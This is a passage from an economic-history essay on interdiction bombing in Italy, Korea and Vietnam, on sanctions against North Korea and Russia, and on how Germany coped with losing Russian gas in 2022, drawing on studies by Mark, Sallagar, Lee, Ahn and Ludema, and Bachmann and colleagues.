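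An army with small needs can therefore still be vulnerable if all its supplies have to pass through one link with little capacity. The Germans were using perhaps a twentieth of the railways' capacity before the attack, but nearly all of their trucks' capacity after it. Mark judged that an army with twice as many trucks would have had few problems.

### Did the Germans run short?

Another RAND study, Sallagar's *Operation STRANGLE (Italy, Spring 1944)* (1972), concluded that the campaign disrupted German supplies less than the Allies had expected, and helped them win mainly by paralysing German troop movements once the ground offensive began. Sallagar found no critical shortages in the German records, even during that offensive. The two German armies' combined ammunition stocks rose from 32,743 tonnes in mid-March to 37,456 on 11 May, enough for 30 days at the rate they used it in the battle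 that followed.

Mark objects that a defeated army's actual consumption is a poor guide to what it needed. The Germans measured ammunition in standard issues, each nominally enough for ten days of ordinary combat, and thought an army facing a major offensive should have about three. The Tenth Army never had more than one and a half. When the attack came, 39% of its ammunition stocks by weight were types it seldom used, including shells for captured Italian guns. Kesselring admitted on 23 April that the ammunition supply worried him, and one of his generals complained that the army had to watch the Allies gather for an attack because it lacked shells for the only guns that could reach them.

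The two historians are partly answering different questions. The Germans had enough to hold a quiet front, as Sallagar says, but not enough to fight as their own staffs thought necessary. The Tenth Army's fuel stocks support Mark's account, since they fell from 3,129 tonnes to 1,809 in two months with almost no fighting. The Fourteenth Army's stocks rose over the same period, probably because most of the mobile reserve was attached to it and it received more fuel. Both accounts also fit the evidence that the Germans kept supplies coming partly by wearing out trucks and saving fuel they would later need to move their troops.

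### Korea and Vietnam

In 1951 American airmen reused the name Strangle for a campaign against roads in Korea. The front had stopped moving that spring, and the Chinese and North Korean armies used far fewer supplies than the Germans had. In June the US Fifth Air Force claimed to have destroyed 827 vehicles. But its pilots were seeing more and more traffic, and in early July the United Nations Command's intelligence staff estimated that the enemy was adding 800 tons a day to its stocks, according to the website Weapons and Warfare. That surplus was more than an American armoured division had used each day when attacking in Europe. By September the Allies feared a new offensive, and the Fifth Air Force's historian noted that the attacks on roads were "not proving too successful".

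The attack on North Korea's railways also failed. Mark attributes this mainly to Chinese fighters and anti-aircraft guns, which limited the damage to what repair crews could fix. The Fifth Air Force was losing aircraft faster than it could replace them, although its loss rate was modest. Trucks were hard to attack because the Chinese spread their supplies among thousands of them and drove at night, when American aircraft could seldom find them. Road networks also have many alternative routes and are easier to repair than railways.

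In Vietnam, communist forces in the South had even more control over how much they used. They fought largely as guerrillas and could often avoid a battle until they had the supplies for it. A cut in deliveries might postpone an attack, but it would seldom leave them short in the middle of one. Their supplies came from North Vietnam along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a dense network of roads through southern Laos. By the early 1970s the Americans had gunships with sensors that could find trucks in the dark, but North Vietnamese anti-aircraft fire was close to driving the gunships out of Laos when the campaign there ended in 1972.

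It ended because North Vietnam began a conventional invasion of the South that spring, the Easter Offensive, with tanks and heavy artillery. An army fighting like this needs much more fuel and ammunition than guerrillas do, so it should have been easier to starve of supplies. The US Air Force also had guided bombs, which made bridges much easier to hit. It destroyed virtually every major bridge it knew of in North Vietnam, but convoys still filled the roads every night. In the north they drove by day as well, because missiles and guns kept American aircraft from hunting for them. In Mark's view, the bombing never had much chance of seriously slowing the flow of supplies.

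People often explain the failures in Korea and Vietnam by how little the Asian armies consumed. Mark agrees that this mattered a great deal but thinks it is overemphasized. He points out that the German army depended on railways and had few trucks, and that the Allies had far more aircraft than the United States had for the later wars. The Allies had 6,954 fighters and light and medium bombers for the Normandy landings, while the US Air Force had 1,280 tactical aircraft when the Korean War began and about 2,475 in 1972. In Italy the Allies had also beaten the German fighter force before they began to attack the railways, so their pilots could spend their time looking for trucks.

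The Easter Offensive supports this view, because heavier consumption did not make up for the failure to close the roads. Italy also supports it, because the Germans had supply difficulties even on a quiet front. But Mark had no access to Chinese or Vietnamese records, and acknowledges that his chapters on Korea and Vietnam are more conjectural. Better records might show shortages that American pilots could not see, as the German records did for Italy.

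### Complementary force

An army runs short when its need exceeds the capacity of its remaining routes for longer than its stocks can cover the gap. The attacker can cause this by destroying routes and by forcing the army to fight, which increases its need. Suppose bombing has reduced a route to 8% of its original capacity and the army needs 5%. The army can then add the remaining 3% to its stocks each day. If heavy fighting doubles its need to 10%, it falls short by 2% a day, but the stocks from a quiet month would cover that gap for 45 days. The bombing therefore achieves little if the ground attack comes late or soon stops.

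Allied commanders in Italy reached much the same conclusion. On 7 April Ira Eaker, the American general commanding the air forces there, wrote that "what we now need more than anything is some Army support". He wanted ground troops to press the Germans hard enough to make them use up fuel and ammunition. The Office of Strategic Services compared the campaign to a siege without an assault and found no substantial results by the end of April.

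The assault, Operation Diadem, began on 11 May. Allied intelligence had calculated that the Germans would need another 1,000 tons of supplies a day to resist it and could not deliver them. The Allies broke through, relieved Anzio and entered Rome in early June. If Sallagar is right that the Germans still had no critical shortages, the main effect of the fighting was to make them move. Instead of staying in their trenches, they had to shift reserves and retreat along roads under air attack, with worn trucks and little fuel to spare. Spence thinks the Allies could have gained more from the German transport crisis by attacking on a wider front, which would have forced more German units to move.

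Broadberry and Harrison find the same pattern in whole wars. They conclude that economic attack worked only alongside "complementary force", meaning conventional fighting or a credible threat of it. Fighting destroys men and equipment, while blockade and bombing reduce the resources available to replace them. They think Germany could have survived the Allied blockade of the First World War fairly easily if it had not also been fighting on several fronts. Complementary force can also stop a country from seizing supplies elsewhere. Japan could still attack to gain new supplies of oil when it was under sanctions, because the countries imposing them were not ready for war.

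In none of the eight cases did economic attack alone win a long war. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because countries seldom rely only on blockade or bombing in a war they are determined to win. Operation Strangle allows a comparison, because almost eight weeks of heavy bombing with very little ground fighting were followed by a period of both. The German line held through the first period and broke in the second. A large ground offensive might have broken it without the bombing, so this is better evidence that bombing alone was not enough than that bombing was necessary.

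### Delay and cost

Defenders of interdiction reply that starving an army is the wrong standard. Troops who arrive two days late may lose a battle even if they have plenty of food and ammunition. Higgins argued that a division on the move is a much better target than its supply traffic, because it puts thousands of vehicles on the road at once. An army also can't stockpile movement in advance the way it can stockpile supplies. The next table gives his estimates for an infantry division of about 4,000 vehicles on one paved road.

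| Road capacity left | Days for the division to pass | Days to carry one day's supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 25% | 1.67 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 4.16 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 8.32 | 1.10 |

With a tenth of the road's capacity left, the division's supplies still arrive without difficulty, but the division itself takes more than four days to pass instead of ten hours. The difference is greater on railways, where moving the division would take 70 to 80 trains and a day's supplies would fill little more than half of one. Higgins described the analysis as preliminary, and it assumes a single road with no traffic jams or breakdowns. A division with several roads to choose from would lose less time, but the gap between the last two columns is so large that refining the assumptions would probably not close it.

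Similar delays occurred earlier in the Italian campaign. When the Allies landed at Salerno in September 1943, a lack of fuel held up the leading units of a German armoured division by 36 hours, and the German commander later thought the shortage might have decided the battle. Spence reports that in the commander's records the shortage was attributed to Allied attacks on roads and railways, since there was enough fuel in the rear. At Anzio the following January, air attacks delayed the first German counter-attack by six days. These delays mattered because the Allies kept landing more troops. At Cassino that spring, where neither side was trying to advance, a delay of the same length would have made little difference.

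Interdiction also ties up the defender's resources, even when every convoy gets through. In Italy the Germans brought in four or five companies of railway engineers from France and took anti-aircraft guns from cities and factories to guard bridges. But this helps the attacker only if the burden on the defender is large compared with the attacker's own. During Operation Strangle the Allied air forces in the Mediterranean lost 365 aircraft on missions of all kinds, a loss they could easily absorb. In Korea the Americans had to cut back their attacks because they could not replace the aircraft they were losing.

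Mark's stricter test is whether the enemy army fought worse than it otherwise would have. Delay and cost count on this test only when they affect the battle. This seems the better standard for judging a campaign, although it is hard to apply in Korea and Vietnam without the other side's records. The argument for delay is also weaker against guerrillas. Higgins excluded the wars in Southeast Asia from his main conclusion because small units that move on foot and hide when attacked do not need exclusive use of a road.

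## North Korea and Russia under sanctions

Historians of the world wars can read the orders that moved fuel, trucks and nitrogen from one use to another, but outsiders can rarely see such orders in North Korea or Russia. Economists have therefore looked for signs of reallocation in satellite images, market prices and company accounts. They have found fairly good evidence that both regimes protect favoured places and firms. It is much harder to show that scarce inputs moved from civilian uses to weapons, because both countries also found other ways to buy what they needed.

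### Light in North Korea

North Korea publishes almost no economic statistics, so in *International isolation and regional inequality* (2018) the economist Yong Suk Lee used light at night to measure its economic activity. He divided the country into 47,820 squares about a mile across and tracked the brightness of each from 1992 to 2013 in images from American military weather satellites. North Koreans need the state's permission to move, so changes in brightness are more likely to reflect planners' decisions than in most countries, where a city might become brighter only because people had moved there.

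Lee also built an index of sanctions, starting from zero in 1992. The index rises by one whenever a foreign government or the United Nations tightens restrictions on trade, finance, aid or travel, and falls by one whenever they relax them. It fell to −10 by 2003, because the United States and South Korea had eased sanctions while North Korea limited its nuclear programme. It then climbed past its starting point as North Korea tested missiles and bombs. In its simplest form, the equation for square i in year t is

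ln(light_it) = β(P_i × s_t) + μ_i + δ_t + ε_it.

P is 1 for squares in the capital, Pyongyang, and 0 elsewhere, and s is the sanctions index. The term μ absorbs whatever makes a square permanently bright or dark, δ absorbs whatever changes the whole country's light in a given year, and ε is the remaining error. That leaves β, which is roughly the percentage by which each additional sanction widens the gap in light between Pyongyang and the rest of the country. The full version adds similar terms for other kinds of place. Lee's 2016 draft gives these results:

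| Place | Change in light relative to the rest of the country, per additional sanction |
|---|---|
| Sinuiju, the main trading hub on the Chinese border | more than +10% |
| Pyongyang | +1.9% |
| Other areas within 10 km of the Chinese border | +1.4% |
| Manufacturing cities | +1.0% |
| Kaesong, an industrial park run jointly with South Korea | −3.9% |

A 10% change in light usually goes with about a 3% change in output, so each sanction widened Pyongyang's lead in output by about 0.6%. Ten more sanctions would widen the gap in light by about 21% and the gap in output by about 6%. Pyongyang's lead grew with sanctions on finance and travel, which often targeted the elite. The effect of trade sanctions on that lead was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

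Lee ruled out several other explanations. Chinese economic growth can't easily account for the brighter border, because the border areas grew relatively darker when sanctions eased, even though China was booming. Illegal migration to the cities should have brightened their outskirts most, but the centres brightened more. Mining areas also seemed to gain from sanctions, but this apparent gain disappeared once Lee allowed for the world price of coal.

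The study's main weakness is that the index changes only from year to year, with one long fall followed by one long rise. Anything else that followed the same path could look like an effect of sanctions, and the 1990s famine came during the fall. The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Efficacy of Economic Sanctions Against North Korea*, a later study of night lights, finds that each sanction widened Pyongyang's lead by only about 0.4%.

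Night-light data also cannot distinguish a lamp in a flat from a lamp in a munitions factory. Lee found no effect of sanctions on light around military bases, though the army may hide its lights, and no clear effect at Yongbyon, the main nuclear site. His results therefore suggest that the rulers protected their capital, but reveal very little about whether they protected the weapons programme. About 87% of the squares never showed any light, so the satellites would have missed losses there too.

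North Korea also lost less of its supply than the growing list of sanctions suggests. For most of the period China did not enforce them, and by 2013 it accounted for more than 80% of North Korea's trade. North Korea bought fewer kinds of goods from fewer partners, but its total trade kept growing. In the threshold model, the share of supply removed (d) stayed small, so the regime did not have to give up much. The brighter lights at Sinuiju probably reflect this shift to Chinese suppliers, while Pyongyang's are better evidence of favouritism.

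### The sanctions of 2016 and 2017

The United Nations imposed much broader sanctions in 2016 and 2017, banning goods that had made up almost 60% of North Korea's trade. In *The Economic Costs of Trade Sanctions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared 174 counties. They identified each county's industries from companies mentioned in two state newspapers, then calculated how exposed those industries were to the bans. For every additional ten percentage points of exposure to export bans, a county lost about 2.9% more of its night-time light between 2013 and 2019. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimated that the sanctions reduced manufacturing output by 12.9% and real incomes by about 15%.

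Kim and colleagues' evidence on imported inputs is less clear. Counties whose factories relied on banned inputs did not lose significantly more light between 2013 and 2019, though they did between 2014 and 2019. These counties had much of the country's heavy industry, which the government was already favouring, so it may have kept some of their factories supplied. When Kim and colleagues add subsidies for the banned inputs to their model, manufacturing output falls by 9.6% instead of 12.9%, but real incomes fall further because households pay for the subsidies. This is the displacement effect in a model, although nobody outside North Korea knows whether the government paid such subsidies.

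Market prices are another hint that the regime favoured Pyongyang. After the bans, the prices of eight kinds of restricted imports rose by about 17% in Pyongyang and 43% in five other cities. With so few products, the difference could easily be due to chance. *Are economic sanctions against North Korea effective?* (2021) finds that growth in night light slowed only slightly in Pyongyang and the border cities, but more in coal-mining cities. But the United Nations had banned coal, North Korea's main export, so the mining cities would have suffered even if the government had reallocated nothing.

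North Korea paused its missile tests in 2018 and resumed them in 2019. A shortage of parts might have contributed to the pause, but the country was also holding summits with the United States, so the pause isn't proof that sanctions had affected the weapons programme. Broadberry and Harrison describe a similar difficulty with the Western embargo on communist countries during the Cold War. Its economic effects were small and hard to separate from the much larger costs of central planning.

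### Russian firms after 2014

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union sanctioned particular people and companies instead of the whole economy. In *The Sword and the Shield*, Ahn and Ludema (2017) could therefore compare sanctioned firms with other firms in the same country and industry. They followed 545 targets, 2,392 of their subsidiaries and about 78,000 other firms from 2012 to 2016. Like the British comparison of bombed and spared towns, this method removes the effect of shocks common to both groups, such as the fall in oil prices. Compared with the other firms, the sanctioned firms lost on average about a quarter of their revenue, half of their assets and a third of their employees.

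Ahn and Ludema then used three official lists to identify 374 firms that the Russian government considered strategic. These were firms important to national security, firms that the government called the "backbone" of the economy, and major financial institutions. Forty of the 374 firms were under sanctions. The next table converts the study's estimates into percentages.

| Change relative to firms not under sanctions | Other sanctioned firms | Strategic sanctioned firms |
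|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −27% | −1% |
| Assets | −51% | −32% |
| Employees | −35% | −20% |

About a month after the sanctions began, the Russian state helped Bank Rossiya by giving it the sole contract to service the wholesale electricity market, worth $36 billion. VTB, another bank under sanctions, asked for $5.4 billion in state capital. Ahn and Ludema estimate that replacing the strategic firms' lost revenue cost the government at least $13 billion. In their model, sanctions raise a firm's costs by cutting it off from foreign inputs. If the government needs the firm's product badly enough, it pays the firm to make up the loss.

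But money doesn't replace a missing machine or component. The same model predicts that a protected firm's output will fall as much as an unprotected firm's, even though its revenue holds up. Ahn and Ludema had no direct measure of output, so they used employment instead. Employment fell less at strategic firms, but the evidence for that difference is fairly weak. The study is therefore good evidence that Russia shifted the financial cost of sanctions away from favoured firms, but much weaker evidence that it moved scarce inputs to them.

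Some of the protection may also have been ordinary military spending. Russia was rearming, and arms makers might have received larger orders even without sanctions. The comparison within industries removes some of this effect, but the estimate of shielding does not separately account for growth among strategic firms that were not sanctioned. State ownership does not explain the result, since Ahn and Ludema found that it made no significant difference once they accounted for strategic status.

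The losses did not last long. According to the University of Florida's *Sanctions on Russia's businesses haven't worked* (2023), the firms adapted by reorganising subsidiaries, changing supply chains or seeking government support. Ahn similarly said, in a talk summarised in RIETI's *The Sword and the Shield* (2022), that the overall effect was large in 2014, smaller in 2015 and gone by 2016. Firms that depended on Western services with no good substitute suffered most. Heavy use of Western inputs in general made no significant difference, presumably because firms could replace many of them.

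The 2017 paper puts the total cost at about 1.4% of Russian GDP. In his 2022 talk, Ahn put it at 4.2%, or 7.5% including what the state spent on shielding. Ahn also thought the sanctions had strengthened Vladimir Putin, because wealthy businessmen now depended on him to decide whom the state would rescue.

### Cars and drones since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments restricted sales of electronics and machinery to all of Russia, and many foreign companies left. Russian car production fell by about two-thirds that year, to roughly 450,000. The government let manufacturers sell cars without airbags or anti-lock brakes, and in June AvtoVAZ, the maker of Lada, restarted production with a simplified car that had neither.

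Russian weapons production grew despite sanctions. Russia bought Shahed attack drones from Iran in 2022 and then began making its own version. By 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russian factories were making about 2,700 a month. American officials said that sanctions slowed Russian missile production for at least six months in 2022, but that it had passed its pre-war level by 2023.

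This is weaker evidence of reallocation from cars to missiles than it appears, because it could have happened without any parts moving from car factories to weapons factories. Airbag units can't be used in missiles, and cars lost their safety features because foreign suppliers had stopped delivering them. Arms makers may have been better at finding new suppliers. Later car production is even weaker evidence, because high interest rates and competition from imported cars were hurting AvtoVAZ's sales when it moved to a four-day week in September 2025.

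In May 2022 Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, told senators that Ukrainians had found Russian military equipment full of chips taken from dishwashers and refrigerators. This is the best-known claim that Russia reallocated parts directly from civilian goods to military ones. But manufacturers sell the same simple chips for many purposes, so a chip of a type common in dishwashers did not necessarily come from one.

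There is much more evidence that Russia kept buying parts abroad. The FREE Network, a group of economic research institutes, notes that Russian drones and missiles still contained Western-made parts after several rounds of sanctions. Economists at the Kyiv School of Economics found that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of the goods most important to its weapons were only about 10% lower in value than before the sanctions. Much of this trade went through China, Hong Kong and Turkey. If Russia lost only 10% of its supply, it would have had little need to take anything from civilians.

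But the quantity of goods probably fell by more than their value, because Russia was paying higher prices. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that between 2021 and 2024, the prices of restricted goods that China sold to Russia rose by 87%, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere. If Russia had paid 87% more for all its restricted imports in 2023, a 10% fall in their value would have meant that their quantity fell by about half. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that Russia could have faced a serious shortage even when the value of its trade suggested easy evasion.

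Where the parts came from also matters for policy. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the United States has largely failed to stop its rivals from acquiring the means to wage war. It recommends more secondary sanctions, which punish companies in other countries for trading with the target. These could do a lot of damage if arms factories depend on smuggled parts, but much less, at least for a while, if the factories can take what they need from civilian industry.

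### Would Russia have made more weapons without sanctions?

Defenders of sanctions argue that Russia's rising weapons output does not show that sanctions failed. Russia might have made more weapons, or better ones, without them. It greatly increased military spending after the invasion, so output could rise even if each missile cost more and took longer to make. A factory that replaces a precise component with a cheaper one may deliver the same number of missiles, but fewer of them will hit their targets. Monthly production totals would not show any of this, just as Germany's armaments index did not show how much output bombing had prevented.

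The sceptics' best reply is that a state at war may care very little about the extra cost. Chips are a small part of the price of a missile, so even doubling their price need not reduce production much. This is convincing for common chips that Russia can buy through many intermediaries, but less so for precision machine tools, which have fewer suppliers and need foreign servicing and spare parts.

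Comparing different weapons could help to show whether sanctions held back production. If they did, output of weapons that need many restricted parts should have fallen behind output of weapons that need few, after allowing for how much the army ordered of each. Analysts would also need failure rates, because a count of finished missiles doesn't distinguish working ones from defective ones.

Testing for reallocation requires evidence of where parts came from. Many chips carry codes that show when they were made. A chip made in 2024 and found in a Russian missile must have entered the country after the sanctions began, so it cannot have come from a civilian stock that Russia already held, though an importer may have bought it for civilian use. An older chip could have come from a military stockpile, a civilian factory or a foreign warehouse. Only factory and customs records could identify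 the source, and to establish reallocation they would need to show that civilian firms lost parts that arms makers then received.

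## Germany without Russian gas, 2022

The effect of losing Russian gas on Germany is easier to judge than the effect of sanctions on Russia, because several groups published forecasts before the gas stopped. For Russia, economists have to estimate how much the country would have produced without sanctions.

In 2020 Germany bought about 55% of its gas from Russia. Gas supplied more than a quarter of the country's energy. Ships could bring oil and coal from elsewhere, but the gas came through pipelines, and Germany had no terminals for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled into a liquid so that ships can carry it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued over whether to stop buying Russian gas and what would happen if Russia stopped selling it.

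### The March forecast

Bachmann and colleagues wrote *What if?* in ten days and published it on 7 March 2022. They assumed that all Russian gas would stop and that extra LNG would replace only a small part of it, leaving a gap equal to 50% of German gas consumption. Power stations could burn coal instead, which would cut gas consumption by almost 20%. Households, services and industry would then face a shortfall of 30% of the country's gas, or about 8% of its energy.

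Bachmann and colleagues also needed an elasticity of substitution between gas and everything else. Most earlier studies of how far gas use falls within a year of a price rise had found values between 0.15 and 0.25. Those studies rarely covered a shock as large as the loss of a country's main supplier, so the team chose 0.1 as a precaution.

Gas made up about 1% of national spending. With an elasticity of 0.1, the exponent ρ in the constant-elasticity formula is −9. If gas falls from 1 to 0.7 and all other inputs stay at 1, output is

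Y = (0.01 × 0.7⁻⁹ + 0.99)^(−1/9) = (0.248 + 0.99)^(−1/9) ≈ 0.977.

Output therefore falls by 2.3%. With fixed ratios it would fall by 30%, however small the share of gas in total costs.

The next table repeats the calculation for other elasticities and cuts. The cuts include 41%, the share of its normal supply that Germany lost from Russia, and 20%, the actual fall in its gas use.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output loss if gas falls 20% | If gas falls 30% | If gas falls 41% |
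|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed ratios) | 20% | 30% | 41% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11.3% | 24.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 8.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Bachmann and colleagues rejected an elasticity of zero partly because of what it implies for prices. If gas is the only thing in short supply and nothing can replace any of it, an extra worker adds nothing to output, so wages would fall to zero and all of the country's spending would go to gas. Very low elasticities have similar but milder implications. Even at 0.1, a 30% cut would raise spending on gas from 1% of the national total to 20%. In their 2024 revision, Bachmann and colleagues cite a rise of that size as an example of an unreasonable prediction, so their 2.3% was already pessimistic.

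The 2.3% loss is a share of national spending and equals 2.2% of GDP. A more detailed model, with 40 countries and 30 industries that buy from one another, gave a loss of only 0.2% to 0.3%. Neither calculation included how a recession can deepen as people who lose income spend less. Bachmann and colleagues made some allowance for this in their published range of 0.5% to 3% of GDP.

### Forecasts of collapse

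Other forecasters expected much more damage. A think tank financed by trade unions predicted a loss of 6% of GDP. In a study paid for by the German trade union federation, the economist Tom Krebs predicted a loss of up to 12%. The consultancy Prognos, working for a business association, predicted 12.7%. Michael Hüther, who heads an institute funded by industry, warned of 2.5 to 3 million more unemployed. The Bundesbank, which had no such sponsor, forecast a loss of about 5%.

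The government sided with the pessimists and kept buying Russian gas. Annalena Baerbock, the foreign minister, said the lights would go out in Germany without it. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that "don't really work".

The pessimists expected the damage to spread along chains of production. With less gas, glassworks would make fewer bottles, so less medicine would be bottled, and hospitals would be unable to treat patients. This assumes a fixed ratio of inputs to output at every step. American planners had expected something similar when they bombed German ball-bearing plants in 1943.

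Industrialists knew their own plants far better than the economists did, but many of them had also bet on cheap Russian gas and wanted to keep it. Martin Brudermüller, the head of BASF, told a newspaper at the end of March that losing that gas could cause Germany's worst crisis since the Second World War. That same month, according to Moll and colleagues, BASF said publicly that half its usual gas would be enough to keep its main site at Ludwigshafen running.

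Hassan compared what executives told the public with what they told investors. In the third quarter of 2022, gas supply accounted for about 2% of the mentions of risk in the investor calls of 190 German firms, and inflation for almost 8%. Executives have reason to sound calm to investors, so these figures probably understate their worries. But firms that expected to shut down would have found it hard to avoid the subject.

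### What happened

In June 2022 Russia cut the flow through Nord Stream 1, its main pipeline to Germany, to 40% of the usual level. It later reduced the flow to about 20% and stopped it on 31 August. Moll and colleagues compare German gas use from July 2022 to March 2023 with the average for the same months in 2019 to 2021.

| User | Normal use (TWh) | Use in 2022–23 (TWh) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
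| Industry | 373 | 276 | −26% |
| Households and small businesses | 339 | 281 | −17% |
| Power stations | 87 | 85 | −2% |
| Total | 799 | 642 | −20% |

The economy did not collapse. GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022 as a whole, although it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. To estimate the cost of the cut-off, Bachmann and colleagues compare GDP with a joint forecast that Germany's five main economic institutes made in spring 2022. From July 2022 to June 2023 GDP was 1.9% below the forecast, and the gap had widened to 3% by the end of that year.

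This estimate attributes everything that went wrong to gas, so it may be too high. It may also miss some of the damage, because the institutes already knew about the war and high energy prices when they made their forecast. But neither error could be large enough to make the forecasts of 12% correct. GDP barely changed over the period, so those forecasts could be right only if Germany would otherwise have grown by about 12%.

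Industrial production hardly fell, although gas use fell by about 26%. If industry needed gas in a fixed ratio to output, production would have fallen by the same percentage. Production dropped by close to 20% in the energy-intensive industries, which make chemicals, metals, paper, glass, cement and refined fuels. But these industries accounted for only about 16% of industrial production, so their losses alone would lower the total by about 3%. Other industries showed little sign of the predicted chain of failures. Their production declined only slightly, although many of them buy chemicals, metals and glass.

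Imports help explain why the losses did not spread, since factories could buy materials made abroad instead of relying on those made with gas in Germany. BASF made much less ammonia at Ludwigshafen, where gas was expensive, and imported it instead, including some from its own plant in the United States. Germany's net imports of several other energy-intensive products, such as aluminium and plastics, also rose. Matthias Mertens and Steffen Müller, whose work Moll and colleagues cite, found that making just 300 products accounted for about 90% of German industry's gas use, and that most of those products were widely traded.

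High prices had turned the production of ammonia in Germany into a low-priority use of gas.

Production cuts probably do not account for all of industry's savings. Even if the energy-intensive industries had used all of industry's gas and burned as much per ton as before, a 20% fall in their production would explain only 20 of the 26 percentage points. The rest would have to come from switching fuels, wasting less or first cutting the products that needed the most gas, as BASF did with ammonia. Some glassmakers switched their furnaces to fuel oil, and the copper producer Aurubis told investors it could make its steam with oil or electricity. Moll and colleagues did not yet have figures for gas use in each industry, so they could not say how much each method saved.

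### New gas and lower use

Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its normal use and also put about 10% more than usual into storage. Extra gas from other countries covered 33 percentage points of this gap and lower consumption covered about 20, so new supply covered roughly three-fifths of it.

Bachmann and colleagues had expected new supplies to replace much less of the Russian gas than they did, and power stations to cut their gas use much more. But French nuclear reactors were down for maintenance and a drought reduced hydroelectric output, so Europe still needed its gas-fired plants. The two errors partly offset each other, but the cut that households and firms had to absorb was still smaller than the 30% in the forecast. This made 2022 a milder test of the forecast than they had intended.

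We can estimate Germany's flexibility from the price rise. At the peak, spending on gas rose from about 1% of the national total to 4%. In the simple formula, that rise and a 20% fall in gas use imply an elasticity of about 0.14, slightly higher than the value used in the study. The estimate is rough because the peak was brief and buyers in other countries also affected the price. At that elasticity, a 41% loss of gas would have reduced output by about 3.5%, and a 20% loss by about 0.5%.

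New supply therefore explains why Germany had to give up only a fifth of its gas, while substitution and reallocation explain why output fell so little as a result. If production had required gas in a fixed ratio to output, the new supply would have halved the loss, but output would still have fallen by 20%. New supply and these adjustments also worked better together than either would have alone, because the first savings are easy and later ones become much harder.

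Norway provided about half of the additional gas, and most of the rest was LNG, which arrived mainly through ports in the Netherlands, Belgium and France. The terminals Germany hurriedly built on its own coast contributed little that winter because the first opened only in mid-December.

Some of the apparent new supply was gas reallocated among countries. James Hamilton, an economist who commented on Moll and colleagues' paper, thinks this was the biggest reason the damage was small. Before the war, Germany had passed much of its imported gas on to its neighbours. Its pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres a month, but its exports fell too, so its net imports fell by only about 2 billion. The neighbours could manage partly because they were also using less gas, and consumption across the European Union fell by 18%.

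Europe also outbid other buyers for LNG. Asian LNG imports fell by about 8% in 2022, though a slow recovery from the pandemic may explain part of that. Germany was rich enough to pass some of its shortage on to countries that could not pay as much. Britain had similarly used its credit in North America to replace lost supplies in the First World War.

Gas is also unusually easy to reallocate. It is nearly the same everywhere, and a network of pipelines connects its users, so gas that a Dutch household saves can reach a German factory. In a discussion of the paper among economists, Benjamin Harris asked why the recent shortage of computer chips had done more damage than the loss of Russian gas. One likely reason is that a carmaker usually can't use a chip designed for something else.

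### Weather, subsidies and preparation

The most common objection is that Germany was lucky with the weather. The winter averaged 2.9°C, slightly colder than the 3.0°C average of the previous four. Moll and colleagues also compared daily temperatures in 2022 with the long-term warming trend and found that the year was a little milder than expected. This reduced gas use by about 18 TWh, roughly an eighth of the year's total savings of about 142 TWh. October was unusually warm, but storage was nearly full by then, so Germany had little room for the gas it saved.

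A very cold year could have added about 61 TWh to consumption. Germany still had about 160 TWh in storage when the winter ended, so it could have met that demand too, although prices would have been higher.

Subsidies could have removed the reason to save gas. Several European governments capped the price of gas, but Germany paid each household an amount based on its past use, which did not shrink if the household used less. If a household normally used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and its price rose from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, its annual bill would rise from €500 to €2,500 if it used the same amount. The government would pay it €1,040, which is 80% of its past use times the difference between 25 and 12 cents. Each kilowatt-hour it saved would still cut its bill by 25 cents, compared with 12 cents under a price cap of 12 cents.

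The payments also supported household spending, so GDP might have fallen further without them. The March forecast had already assumed that the government would cushion the effect on demand, but its estimate of lost GDP left out what taxpayers would later pay for that help. People also saved gas for reasons other than price. Household use fell below normal in March 2022, before most people's bills had risen, and Hamilton suspects that many Germans turned down their heating because they were appalled by the war.

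A stronger objection is that Germany had time to prepare. From April to August 2022 it imported about 100 TWh of Russian gas, some of which went into storage. Moll and colleagues subtract all 100 TWh from the 160 TWh left in storage at the end of the following winter. The remaining 60 TWh would have filled about a quarter of Germany's storage, so they conclude that the country could have coped if Russian gas had stopped on 1 April.

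That calculation is fairly convincing about whether Germany would have had enough gas, but much less so about the cost. It assumes that Germany would have obtained as much gas from elsewhere, even though all of Europe would have been competing for it months earlier. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier stop would probably have raised prices and economic costs, though people would also have started saving gas sooner.

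Companies had also begun preparing before the invasion. Russia began holding back gas in 2021, and the price rose from less than €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of that year to a peak of almost €150 in December. By the time Nord Stream stopped, German firms had faced high prices for about a year. A cut without warning would have been a harder test of their ability to adapt.

### Lasting losses in heavy industry

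German heavy industry has not recovered. Clean Energy Wire's *German industry used less energy in 2025 amid high prices* (2026) reports that industrial energy use fell by 9% in 2022 and 8% in 2023, rose by 2% in 2024 and fell by 2.9% in 2025. These changes put it about 17% below its 2021 level. Energy-intensive industries in particular reduced production in 2025.

Production was still weak in 2026. Output in the energy-intensive industries rose by 0.2% in May, according to *Produktion im Mai 2026* (2026), a release from Destatis, the federal statistics office. Destatis' *Produktion im Juli 2026* (2026) reported that this output fell by 1.7% in July, when production in industry, construction and energy together was 1.6% lower than a year earlier.

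These losses are consistent with the March forecast, which covered only the first year and put the heaviest losses in energy-intensive industries. But they show harm that a one-year GDP figure does not capture. Economists usually expect elasticities to rise over time as firms find more ways to adapt, which limits the damage to a country. Firms can also adapt by moving production abroad permanently, however, and a chemical worker in Ludwigshafen may lose a job because the rest of German industry can easily import ammonia.

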